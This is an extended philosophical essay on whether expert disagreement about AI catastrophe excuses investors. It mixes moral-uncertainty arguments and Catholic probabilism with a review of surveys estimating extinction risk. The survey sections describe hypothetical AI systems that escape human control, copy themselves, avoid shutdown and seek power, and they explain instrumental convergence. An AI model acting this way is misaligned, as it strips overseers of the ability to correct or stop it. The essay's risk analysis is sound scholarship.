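One objection is that this rewards dogmatism. Irene, who believed the first essays she read, has a better excuse than an investor who read both sides and came away unsure. But Irene is excused only if her certainty is not her own fault, and Guerrero thinks high stakes make that harder to show. He imagines two people checking whether an abandoned house is empty. Jack is counting the town's residents, so he can knock, shout and leave, but Jill is about to demolish the house, so she ought to look in every room. If Jill only knocks and shouts, she might have as much evidence as Jack, but she should not act on it. Irene's situation is more like Jill's because the stakes are high.

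Guerrero's principle allows an exception. Douglas would not be to blame for killing the pig if he believed that a weighty moral reason compelled him to. Profit doesn't count as one. Guerrero says that someone who kills an animal of uncertain status to save one of their twenty cars lacks a substantial enough reason, and a fund that could put the same money into a hundred other companies has even less of one. A hope of curing diseases might count, and so might a belief that this company will make the whole industry safer, but the investor must have reached that belief after an inquiry that matches the stakes. Guerrero also says that the person must think the balance of moral reasons requires the act, not just permits it. Very few investors would say they were morally required to buy the shares.

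That is a demanding test, and Guerrero considers whether it would condemn too much, since nobody who gets into a car knows for certain that they won't kill someone. He suggests that a principle like this might apply only to people who are less than about 80% confident that no harm will follow. A single cut-off can't be right, though. It would allow someone to drive with a 15% chance of killing a pedestrian, or to invest in a company that they think has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. The confidence that a person needs should rise with the harm, as it does in an expected-value version that Guerrero considers. If Douglas thinks there is a 50% chance that killing the pig does 100 units of harm, he needs a benefit worth more than 50 units to justify killing it. Guerrero prefers the looser wording because people seldom have numbers like these, but for a risk to everybody the arithmetic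 seems a better guide than the 80% mark. It also avoids condemning everyone who funds a new technology with disputed dangers, because a small enough chance of a limited harm is easy to outweigh.

### The argument that moral doubt does not matter

Some philosophers reject this way of thinking about moral doubt. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, argues that being unsure whether an act is wrong gives you no reason to avoid it. In his example, Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded, correctly in the story, that it is permissible, but she isn't completely certain. Weatherson thinks she can have the steak, even though tofu is definitely permissible and so the safer choice.

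One of Weatherson's arguments is that the simplest rule for playing safe undermines itself. Under this rule, it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. Suppose Martha accepts the rule and has a slight doubt about whether eating meat is permissible. She can then work out that eating meat is definitely wrong for her, so she can't have just a slight doubt. Anyone who accepts the rule has to be certain that eating meat is permissible or certain that it isn't, which is absurd for a question this hard. Weatherson grants that more careful rules, including Guerrero's, escape this argument. From the fact that an act might be wrong, Guerrero infers that it is blameworthy, not that it is wrong.

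Weatherson's other argument concerns motives. A good person jumps into a river because a child is drowning, not because it is the right thing to do. The philosopher Michael Smith calls the second kind of motive a moral fetish. Martha has already decided that the cow's interests don't outweigh her dinner, so if she orders tofu anyway, she must be doing it for the sake of morality, whatever that turns out to be, and not for the cow. Weatherson compares her with Bruce, who is nearly sure that a good life consists of health, happiness and friendship, but wonders whether great art might count for more. It would be strange for Bruce to skip an evening of video games with friends, which he would enjoy more, and go to a gallery in case great art does count for more.

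Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. If a person's moral beliefs settled what they ought to do, anyone certain of a vicious moral code would be blameless for following it. Her counterexample is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its money. Harman says Max is plainly to blame, since he knows that the people he kills are innocent. In her view, blame depends on whether people care about the things that are in fact important, such as other people's lives, and not on whether they are trying to be moral.

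Harman also gives a milder example, in which Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He has been listening to a conservative speaker who says that teaching women to drive is a grave wrong, and he now gives this view a 10% chance of being true. If we should avoid even a small chance of doing something terribly wrong, Bob should break his promise. Harman thinks he should ignore the 10% and teach Sue to drive.

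These are good arguments, and Bob's case in particular shows that giving every moral view a say can lead to bad behaviour. But they don't apply to doubts about facts, as both philosophers say. Weatherson says that a driver who habitually runs red lights acts wrongly even if she never hits anyone. He also describes Carla, who is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is pretty sure that it contains syrup, but last week she had arsenic in a bottle like it. Even though the bottle does contain syrup, Carla would do something seriously wrong by using it. Harman's example is Barbara, a police officer at a shooting range who has promised her superior that she will practise. Harman says that Barbara should not shoot, because she thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets.

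An investor who doesn't know whether AI will kill people is therefore like Carla and Barbara. Neither Weatherson's argument about motives nor Harman's about Max helps this investor, because refusing to invest would show concern for the people who might die rather than a fetish about morality.

Their arguments do apply to the other half of the disagreement, about how large a risk a company may impose. Recall Chloe from the table in the first section, who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% and that companies may impose up to 20%. If Harman is right, Chloe's moral views make no difference to what she should do. If 20% is in fact acceptable, she can invest even if other people would set the limit lower. If the true limit is 1%, her sincerity doesn't excuse her, because she knew about the 10% chance of catastrophe and helped to impose it anyway. So anyone who uses Harman's argument to escape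 Guerrero's principle also gives up the excuse of moral ignorance. An investor who is wrong about the limit therefore fares worse under Harman's view than under the Ignorance Thesis, and possibly worse than under Guerrero's principle.

Investors may face experts whose disagreement mixes facts and morals. Weatherson discusses a similar case by the philosopher D. Moller. Frank, the dean of a medical school, has to choose between two research plans, and plan A would save him a little paperwork. All ten members of his ethics committee think that plan B is permissible, but four think that plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Weatherson says that Frank should listen if the four know something about what plan A would do to people, because this is an ordinary risk of harm. He says that Frank can ignore them if everyone agrees about the consequences and the four are simply committed followers of Kant.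 Harman makes the same point with another example. An adviser whose values Betsy shares is 90% sure that pressing a red button is a minor duty and 10% sure that it is gravely wrong, but doesn't tell her what the button does. Betsy shouldn't press it, because the adviser's doubt is evidence that the button might kill someone.

Researchers who warn about AI usually make claims about what the systems will do. If an investor hears that a company's staff think its work is gravely wrong, and the investor shares most of their values, the investor is in Betsy's position. The investor should then think a catastrophe more likely than before, even without learning the staff's reasons.

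Miller, in *Can Morally Ignorant Agents Care Enough?*, leaves investors more room for excuse than Harman does. He agrees, for the sake of argument, that blame depends on whether people care enough about what matters, but he points out that someone can care enough about everything that matters and still weigh it badly. In his example, Clark works at a bottling plant, where a machine he monitors has broken down through no fault of his own. If he reports it, as the rules require, his bad-tempered manager will probably cut his overtime, and he won't be able to pay for his children's dental work. If Clark wrongly decides that he may keep quiet, the reason may be that he cares slightly too much about his children's toothache rather than too little about honesty. Miller thinks that moral ignorance can excuse in close calls like this.

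An investor who puts too much weight on curing diseases might have the same excuse, but only if the decision is close and the mistake comes from caring about curing them.

### The hunter and the grave doctor

Catholic theologians argued over much of this in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Priests hearing confession had to decide what to tell people when learned authorities disagreed about whether something was a sin. In 1577 the Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina answered that a person may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. An opinion counted as "probable" if good arguments or serious authorities supported it, so two contradictory opinions could both be probable. Medina's view became known as probabilism, and Thinking Faith (2012), an online Jesuit journal, still calls it "a very respectable view" that people too often ignore.

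The main argument for it was that a doubtful law does not bind. If the experts can't agree that something is forbidden, ordinary people shouldn't have to live as if it were. Rival schools formed on either side, and the accounts in Catholic Answers and Catholic Bridge's *Christian Moral Principles* help to place most of them on a scale:

| School | When may a person act on the permissive opinion? |
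| --- | --- |
| Laxism | Whenever anyone defends it, however weakly |
| Probabilism | When it has solid support, even if the strict opinion is more probable |
| Equiprobabilism | Roughly, when it is about as probable as the strict opinion |
| Probabiliorism | Only when it is more probable than the strict opinion |
| Tutiorism | Only when it is certain |

A later school, compensationism, also considered how important the law was and how useful the act would be, which is close to weighing expected gains against expected losses.

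The excuse from disagreement resembles probabilism but is more modest. A probabilist would say that investors may invest if they have found one serious expert who thinks it permissible. The excuse is only that they aren't to blame if they do.

Blaise Pascal attacked the doctrine of probabilism in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), satirical pamphlets against the Jesuits. In the fifth letter, a Jesuit explains that a single "grave doctor", or respected theologian, can make an opinion probable. The narrator replies that he wants what is sure. The Jesuit adds that a confessor must absolve someone who has followed a probable opinion, even if the confessor thinks it is false. Pascal objected that, with enough learned men writing books, a sinner could find a respectable authority for almost anything. Investors can do the same, because hundreds of qualified people have published views on AI and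 their estimates differ so much that someone with good credentials will support whichever conclusion suits the deal.

According to *Christian Moral Principles*, the Holy See condemned laxism in 1679 and a year later let both probabilism and probabiliorism stand without endorsing either. Mausbach, in *Catholic Moral Teaching*, says that probabilism then displaced its stricter rivals almost completely. So the Holy See condemned only the loosest version of the doctrine Pascal had attacked, and the moderate version became dominant.

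Even probabilists made exceptions. The old *Catholic Encyclopedia*, hosted by New Advent, lists several areas where mere probability is not enough, including the validity of sacraments and the established rights of other people. If you aren't sure whether you have paid a debt, you can't just adopt the opinion that you have. The usual view was that you owe at least a share in proportion to the doubt, so if you think there is an even chance that you have already paid a £100 debt, you owe at least £50. Human Life International, which campaigns against abortion, quotes the doctrine committee of the US bishops as ruling out probabilism "where the risk of taking life is present."

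The standard illustration is a hunter who sees something move in the bushes and can't tell whether it is an animal or a person. Catholic Bridge's *Living a Christian Life* says that the hunter should assume it is a child. The rule applies only when the doubt concerns a fact that affects whether someone is meeting a clear responsibility, and another acceptable course would meet it more surely. The hunter knows that shooting a child is wrong, and he can choose not to shoot. A grave doctor's opinion about hunting law would not help him, because his doubt is about what is in the bushes.

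Probabilists, who let people act on moral doubts, drew the line in the same place as Harman and Weatherson, who think moral doubts are irrelevant. All of them would say that the hunter should not shoot, and their agreement is more impressive because their reasons have little in common.

Some doubts are hard to classify. The journal article *Probabilism and the Early Embryo* sets out the biological evidence about when a human life begins, including that an embryo can split into twins until some time between 14 and 22 days after conception. Two people can agree on all of this evidence and still disagree about whether the embryo is a person, and it isn't obvious that they are in the hunter's position. The chance of an AI catastrophe is a much clearer case. Whether the systems will escape control and kill people is a factual question, like what is in the hunter's bushes, even though nobody can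 check the answer directly.

Unlike the hunter, the investor funds the work but doesn't do it, which reduces their share of the blame but not the danger. The hunter also loses only a deer by waiting, whereas an investor may believe that refusing money to a careful company will leave the field to careless ones. If that is true, the second condition fails, because there is no clearly safer course. This is a serious reply, but it depends on evidence about what would happen without the investment, and expert disagreement about the danger doesn't provide that evidence. The rule applies only when there is a real sign of movement in the bushes, because nobody could hunt if it covered every conceivable risk.

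### How much a blameworthy mistake excuses

The remaining investors, like Irene, honestly believed that the danger was negligible but would have known better if they had been more careful. Under the Ignorance Thesis, they may be to blame for what they did, but the thesis doesn't determine how much.

Goodrich (2023), in *In Defense of Moderation*, discusses a lifeguard, Anne, who pulls a drowning baby from a pool and performs the standard form of resuscitation. The baby dies, but the special procedure for infants would have saved it. Anne didn't know about that procedure because she had slipped out of her training for ten minutes to smoke, knowing that she might miss something important. She is to blame for slipping out. Philosophers whom Goodrich calls liberals think she is to blame only for that. Conservatives think she is also fully to blame for failing to save the baby, and moderates,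 including Goodrich, think she is partly to blame for that failure.

Liberals have a strong argument. At the poolside Anne was doing everything she could to save a life, and it is hard to see how good motives can make someone blameworthy. Goodrich replies that the wrong act itself is a reason to blame Anne. On this view, her good motives would normally excuse her completely, but her recklessness in taking the cigarette break weakens that excuse, so she is still partly to blame for the baby's death.

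In a simplified form of Goodrich's formula, Anne's blame equals the blame she would deserve without any excuse, multiplied by the share of her excuse that the earlier fault cancels. That share grows with the risk she knowingly took. It would be small if she had thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing life-saving information, and much larger if she had thought the chance was one in two. In the previous section's example, a fully responsible investor had a blame of 2. If the same investor had an excuse and carelessness cancelled 40% of it, the blame would be 0.8.

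Goodrich adds a restriction from Philip Robichaud and Jan Willem Wieland that the earlier fault must show too little concern for the same thing that makes the later act wrong. If an investor skips a briefing on the company's safety record because the subject bores them, that fault counts against them when the danger turns out to be real. Skipping a tax briefing where someone happens to mention the danger does not count against them in this way.

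Goodrich writes only about ignorance of facts, which suits investors who misjudged the danger. The moderate view doesn't help investors who knew they didn't know how great the danger was, because they had no false belief to be excused for. Even if false belief excuses better than honest doubt, an investor gains little by avoiding alarming reading. Someone who leaves the colleague's reply unopened to keep a better excuse is taking a larger and more deliberate risk than Anne took with her cigarette, and on Goodrich's scale would have almost no excuse left.

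## How far experts disagree about AI catastrophe, and why

The third premise of the excuse is that informed, competent experts reasonably disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, puts it below 1%, as Field notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). But we can learn little from two extreme estimates about the experts in between, since even a field that mostly agrees can have famous dissenters. Finding out how common each view is requires asking many experts the same question.

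### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known survey of this disagreement is by AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all of them answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that somebody builds it and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Each person also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

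| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

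Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, even though the first can't be more likely than the second. Different people answered the two questions, and their answers probably bunch at round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The share answering 10% or more was only slightly higher for the loss-of-control question (51%, compared with 47%), but that was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The difference between the medians therefore means little.

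Respondents' views were also changing quickly. In 2022 they expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, and a year later they had moved that date to 2047. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its methods *FAQ* lists those results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for human opinion. It put the same question to 241 language models. These models learned from text in which people argue about that question, so their 10% estimate is hardly independent of human opinion.

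In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower while 39% chose faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions were worded differently, so the size of the change is unclear, but the 2023 numbers may well understate how worried researchers are now.

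### Objections to the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because of how AI Impacts framed its questions. One question does tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which is contested. Someone who sees a 60% chance that anybody ever builds it, and a 5% chance of disaster if they do, puts the overall chance of disaster at 0.6 × 5%, or 3%. But this affects only the top row of the table. The three questions about extinction give no such instruction, and their medians are as high or higher.

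Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, partly because the questions are about extinction but don't specify how it would happen. His complaint is fair in that the answers explain little, but the vagueness doesn't seem to have raised the estimates, since the one question that specified a mechanism, loss of control, had the highest median. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers think existential risk is a concern.

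A harder objection to dismiss is that people's estimates of small probabilities may depend on the format in which they answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about human extinction by 2100 in two formats. People who gave a percentage had a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in "1 in X". Their median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts replies that somebody who means 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1 rather than 5, and that this effect has been found only once. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject have presumably seen such comparisons before, and their estimates are similar to everyone else's or slightly higher. These are reasonable replies, but nobody seems to have run the experiment on AI researchers.

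Only 15% of the people whom AI Impacts contacted replied, and worried people might have been more likely to answer. To prevent this, the group paid respondents and sent an invitation that mentioned the future of AI progress but not risk. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as all respondents. So people who care passionately about the subject can't be the reason the median is that high.

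That removes most of the worry about bias, but it raises a doubt about expertise. If people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same number as people who have studied it, the number may have little to do with what either group knows. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

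### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London think that asking researchers for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they emailed 99,516 people in the summer of 2024 who had published AI papers, and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

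In the survey reported in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk. Malicious use came first (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). On another question, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought that the risks are greater. Karanam contrasts these results with the warnings in the headlines.

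The 3.4% slightly understates concern about catastrophe, because the team separately coded worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). The combined share for all five categories is at most 12%, since some answers had more than one code.

Even 12% is a small minority, but it doesn't contradict a median of 5%, because researchers who worry most about other things may still think there is some chance of a catastrophe. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were also more concerned about other things. When asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe from a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues found out what researchers think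 about most, which doesn't tell an investor how likely a catastrophe is.

The survey also had a low response rate. The team reports 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey, and the responses it analysed came from 4.3% of the people it emailed. AI Impacts criticises the team for this and for not reporting any attempt to measure who didn't respond. O'Donovan and colleagues concede that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer, and warn against reading too much into the results.

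Experts who study AI risk disagree about which risks to worry about most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for the five years to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of the experts. AI systems with dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality were each picked by 21.6%.

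### Forecasters and safety leaders

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and world events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and on other threats to humanity, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". They published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them.

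| Group | What they estimated | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 15 experts on existential risk in general, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% |
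| 59 summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

People who think that AI might kill everyone are more likely to take up AI safety as a career, so the summit was bound to attract worried people however large the risk really is. The table therefore doesn't establish that people become more worried as they learn more about the danger. The mean estimate at the summit was 34%, higher than the median, and nobody gave less than 5%. A critic in the field guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of current thinking on AI safety.

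The questions differ too. The summit question didn't mention AI, and one attendee's estimate came mostly from nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The question also covered disempowerment, which is much broader than extinction. Another attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. These differences explain part of the gap between 0.38% and 25%, but much of the gap probably has other causes, because the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question and still differed by a factor of eight.

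The tournament's groups were small, and their medians are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%. Individual answers varied much more, with the middle 90% ranging from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

Answers to the same question can depend on who is asked. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of US voters in a national poll agreed with the statement in July 2023, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

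Forecasters who worry about AI catastrophe are not necessarily bad at forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of, roughly speaking, junior AI professionals. Three-quarters of them had given more than a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and the group's median forecasts for AI's 2025 scores on research-related tests were mostly accurate. But predicting test scores a year ahead is a different skill from predicting whether humanity will survive, and nobody has a track record of predicting that.

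### Why experts differ

One explanation is that many AI experts have never studied the arguments for worrying. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated their familiarity with various concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI risk.

One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown, because these help achieve almost any goal. Many arguments about catastrophe rely on it, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the body of the paper that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Respondents who were familiar with such concepts were more worried. Of those familiar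 with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that we can always just turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who fear a catastrophe have a reason to read about it. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study, and they would produce a correlation like this even if reading had never changed anyone's mind.

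Field tested whether reading changes minds. Each respondent read one of four short passages. One was by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who argues that advanced AI could escape human control, and another was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents' views hardly changed, whichever passage they read. Longer study might have more effect, and only 87 people completed this part of the survey, but the result doesn't suggest that sceptics disagree only because nobody has explained the argument to them.

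Field's other explanation is that experts picture AI in different ways. Some see it as a tool that people control. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off misbehaving systems, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Others see advanced AI as an agent, more like a new species than a piece of software, and expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. These beliefs are correlated, but the experts don't form two neat camps. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both.

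Both explanations leave open whether experts would agree if they talked for long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in spring 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 AI experts who were concerned about the technology and 11 sceptics, mainly superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. They also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

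The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

One of the best cruxes was whether, before 2030, independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to a crux of this kind would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two groups by only one point. On this evidence, the groups don't mainly disagree about what will happen in the next few years, and they could still be far apart in 2030 after watching the same events.

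The two groups were much closer about the distant future. For the next thousand years, the researchers asked about a broader set of harms from AI, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So the sceptics did think that AI could do serious harm, but they doubted that it would cause an existential catastrophe within this century, perhaps because they expected slower change and thought that humanity would have time to adapt.

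The groups also seemed to disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Many sceptics saw the end of humanity as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Many of the concerned thought that building something more intelligent than people is the extraordinary act, so anyone who says it will go well should supply the evidence. Facts about AI seem unlikely to settle this disagreement, which may be why eight weeks of argument had so little effect.

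The project had only 22 participants, whom the organisers picked because they disagreed, so it doesn't show how common either view is. It also took place before most of the recent progress in AI. But the participants paid close attention, argued in good faith and still disagreed. This counts against the idea that experts disagree only because they haven't listened to each other, and makes the project some of the best evidence for the third premise. It gives less support to the claim that both sides were responding well to the evidence, since one side could be badly wrong even if both were equally patient.

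### What experts dispute and what they do not

Groups' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from about 0.1% to 25%. Some of the disagreement is about timing. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave 2047 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, but they gave 2116 for the similar-sounding question about automating every occupation. The summit's median date for AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2033.

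The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts every month. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert on the panel gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, with AI outcompeting any human software engineer and developing new cures for cancer, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader who checked the full report objected that this summary doesn't match the results, so the figures should be treated with some caution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

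People often leave out the timing when they quote probabilities. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several researchers' estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave a greater than 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% and no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because they differ in timeframe and conditions. Williams could even think the overall risk is low, if he expects a slowdown.

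At the summit, people who expected advanced AI sooner tended to give higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, but the correlation between expected date and probability was only −0.25.

Experts also dispute whether people could control advanced AI. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. Grace and colleagues asked about eleven traits that at least some of the best AI systems might have in 2043. The median respondent thought only one of them, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not.

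Hardly any of these surveys ask how much risk would be acceptable, which the first section called *t*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* is an exception. The institute, a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers in 2026, and 61% thought that the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. In the first section's table, that 61% would be with Ana and Dev, who think that development is wrong. The respondents are not AI researchers, and their threshold concerned a national policy rather than one company's conduct, so this is only suggestive. Most respondents also expected human-level AI within a few years, according to the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, in the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers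 Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

Experts disagree much less about whether the danger deserves attention. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on AI safety. In Field's survey, only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Respondents can support safety research without accepting the more alarming arguments, and 55% of those in the AI Impacts survey thought that people's concerns about future AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

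No survey gives an exact count of the experts who put the risk at effectively zero, but some surveys set limits on it. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of their respondents gave non-zero probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. So at most 36% gave zero to extremely bad outcomes, and the share is lower if anyone gave zero only to extremely good ones. Some people who wrote 1% may have meant something much smaller, but 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more.

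The strongest evidence on the other side is a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, which Grace and colleagues summarise. In it, 64% disagreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This doesn't show that most of them put the risk near zero, because "plausible" is a loose word and someone who sees a 2% chance might well disagree. The survey also predates most of the recent progress in AI, and only 327 of a target population of 6,323 took part.

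A sizeable share of experts may think the risk is negligible, but they are a minority in the largest survey that asked for a number. Professional sceptics don't usually say zero. LeCun says less than 1%, and the 11 sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had a median estimate of about one in 830 after eight weeks of hearing the other side.

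## What investors should believe when experts disagree

The fourth premise of the excuse is that investors don't know the answer when experts reasonably disagree. That is hard to deny if knowledge requires near certainty. But the excuse works only if investors who don't know the answer also have no belief to act on, and they usually have one. A patient whose doctors disagree about whether a lump is cancer doesn't know whether it is, but would be foolish to act as if it weren't.

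### When equally good judges disagree

Philosophers who study disagreement usually begin with two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about as often as the other. Christensen thinks both should now be about equally confident in the two answers. This reflects the conciliatory view that disagreement with an equal is a reason to move towards their opinion.

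Adam Elga defends a strict version, which gives both opinions equal weight. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of close horse races, and nobody tells you the results. You start out thinking your friend is as good a judge as you are. If you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own answer whenever you disagreed, you could eventually conclude that you were the better judge, just from the fact that you had disagreed. Elga finds that absurd, so he thinks you should be only 50% confident that you are right.

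On the steadfast view, people may sometimes keep their opinion when others disagree. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, accepts that if two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, their owners should trust neither reading over the other. But he rejects giving both opinions equal weight as a general rule. In earlier work he held that how far each person should move depends on whose opinion originally fitted the evidence better. If the evidence really supports a 20% chance of rain, a forecaster who said 20% has less reason to move than a colleague who said 80%. Kelly also thinks that two people with slightly different degrees of confidence may both be reasonable on the same evidence, so neither needs to change. In *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, he admits he finds it unsettling that people he respects disagree with his thesis, but he doesn't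 think this is a good reason to doubt it.

Leeway in what to believe is harder to accept when a mistake would hurt other people. Christensen describes two doctors who have studied the same patient and discussed the case thoroughly. One is 65% confident in theory A and the other is 65% confident in theory B. The treatment for A is excruciating. Christensen thinks the first doctor would be wrong to grant that the evidence supports both opinions equally well and still prescribe that treatment just because he happened to favor A. An investor who says that reasonable people differ about AI, and that he happens to be an optimist, reasons like this doctor, and most of the people who would suffer if he were wrong are not his clients.

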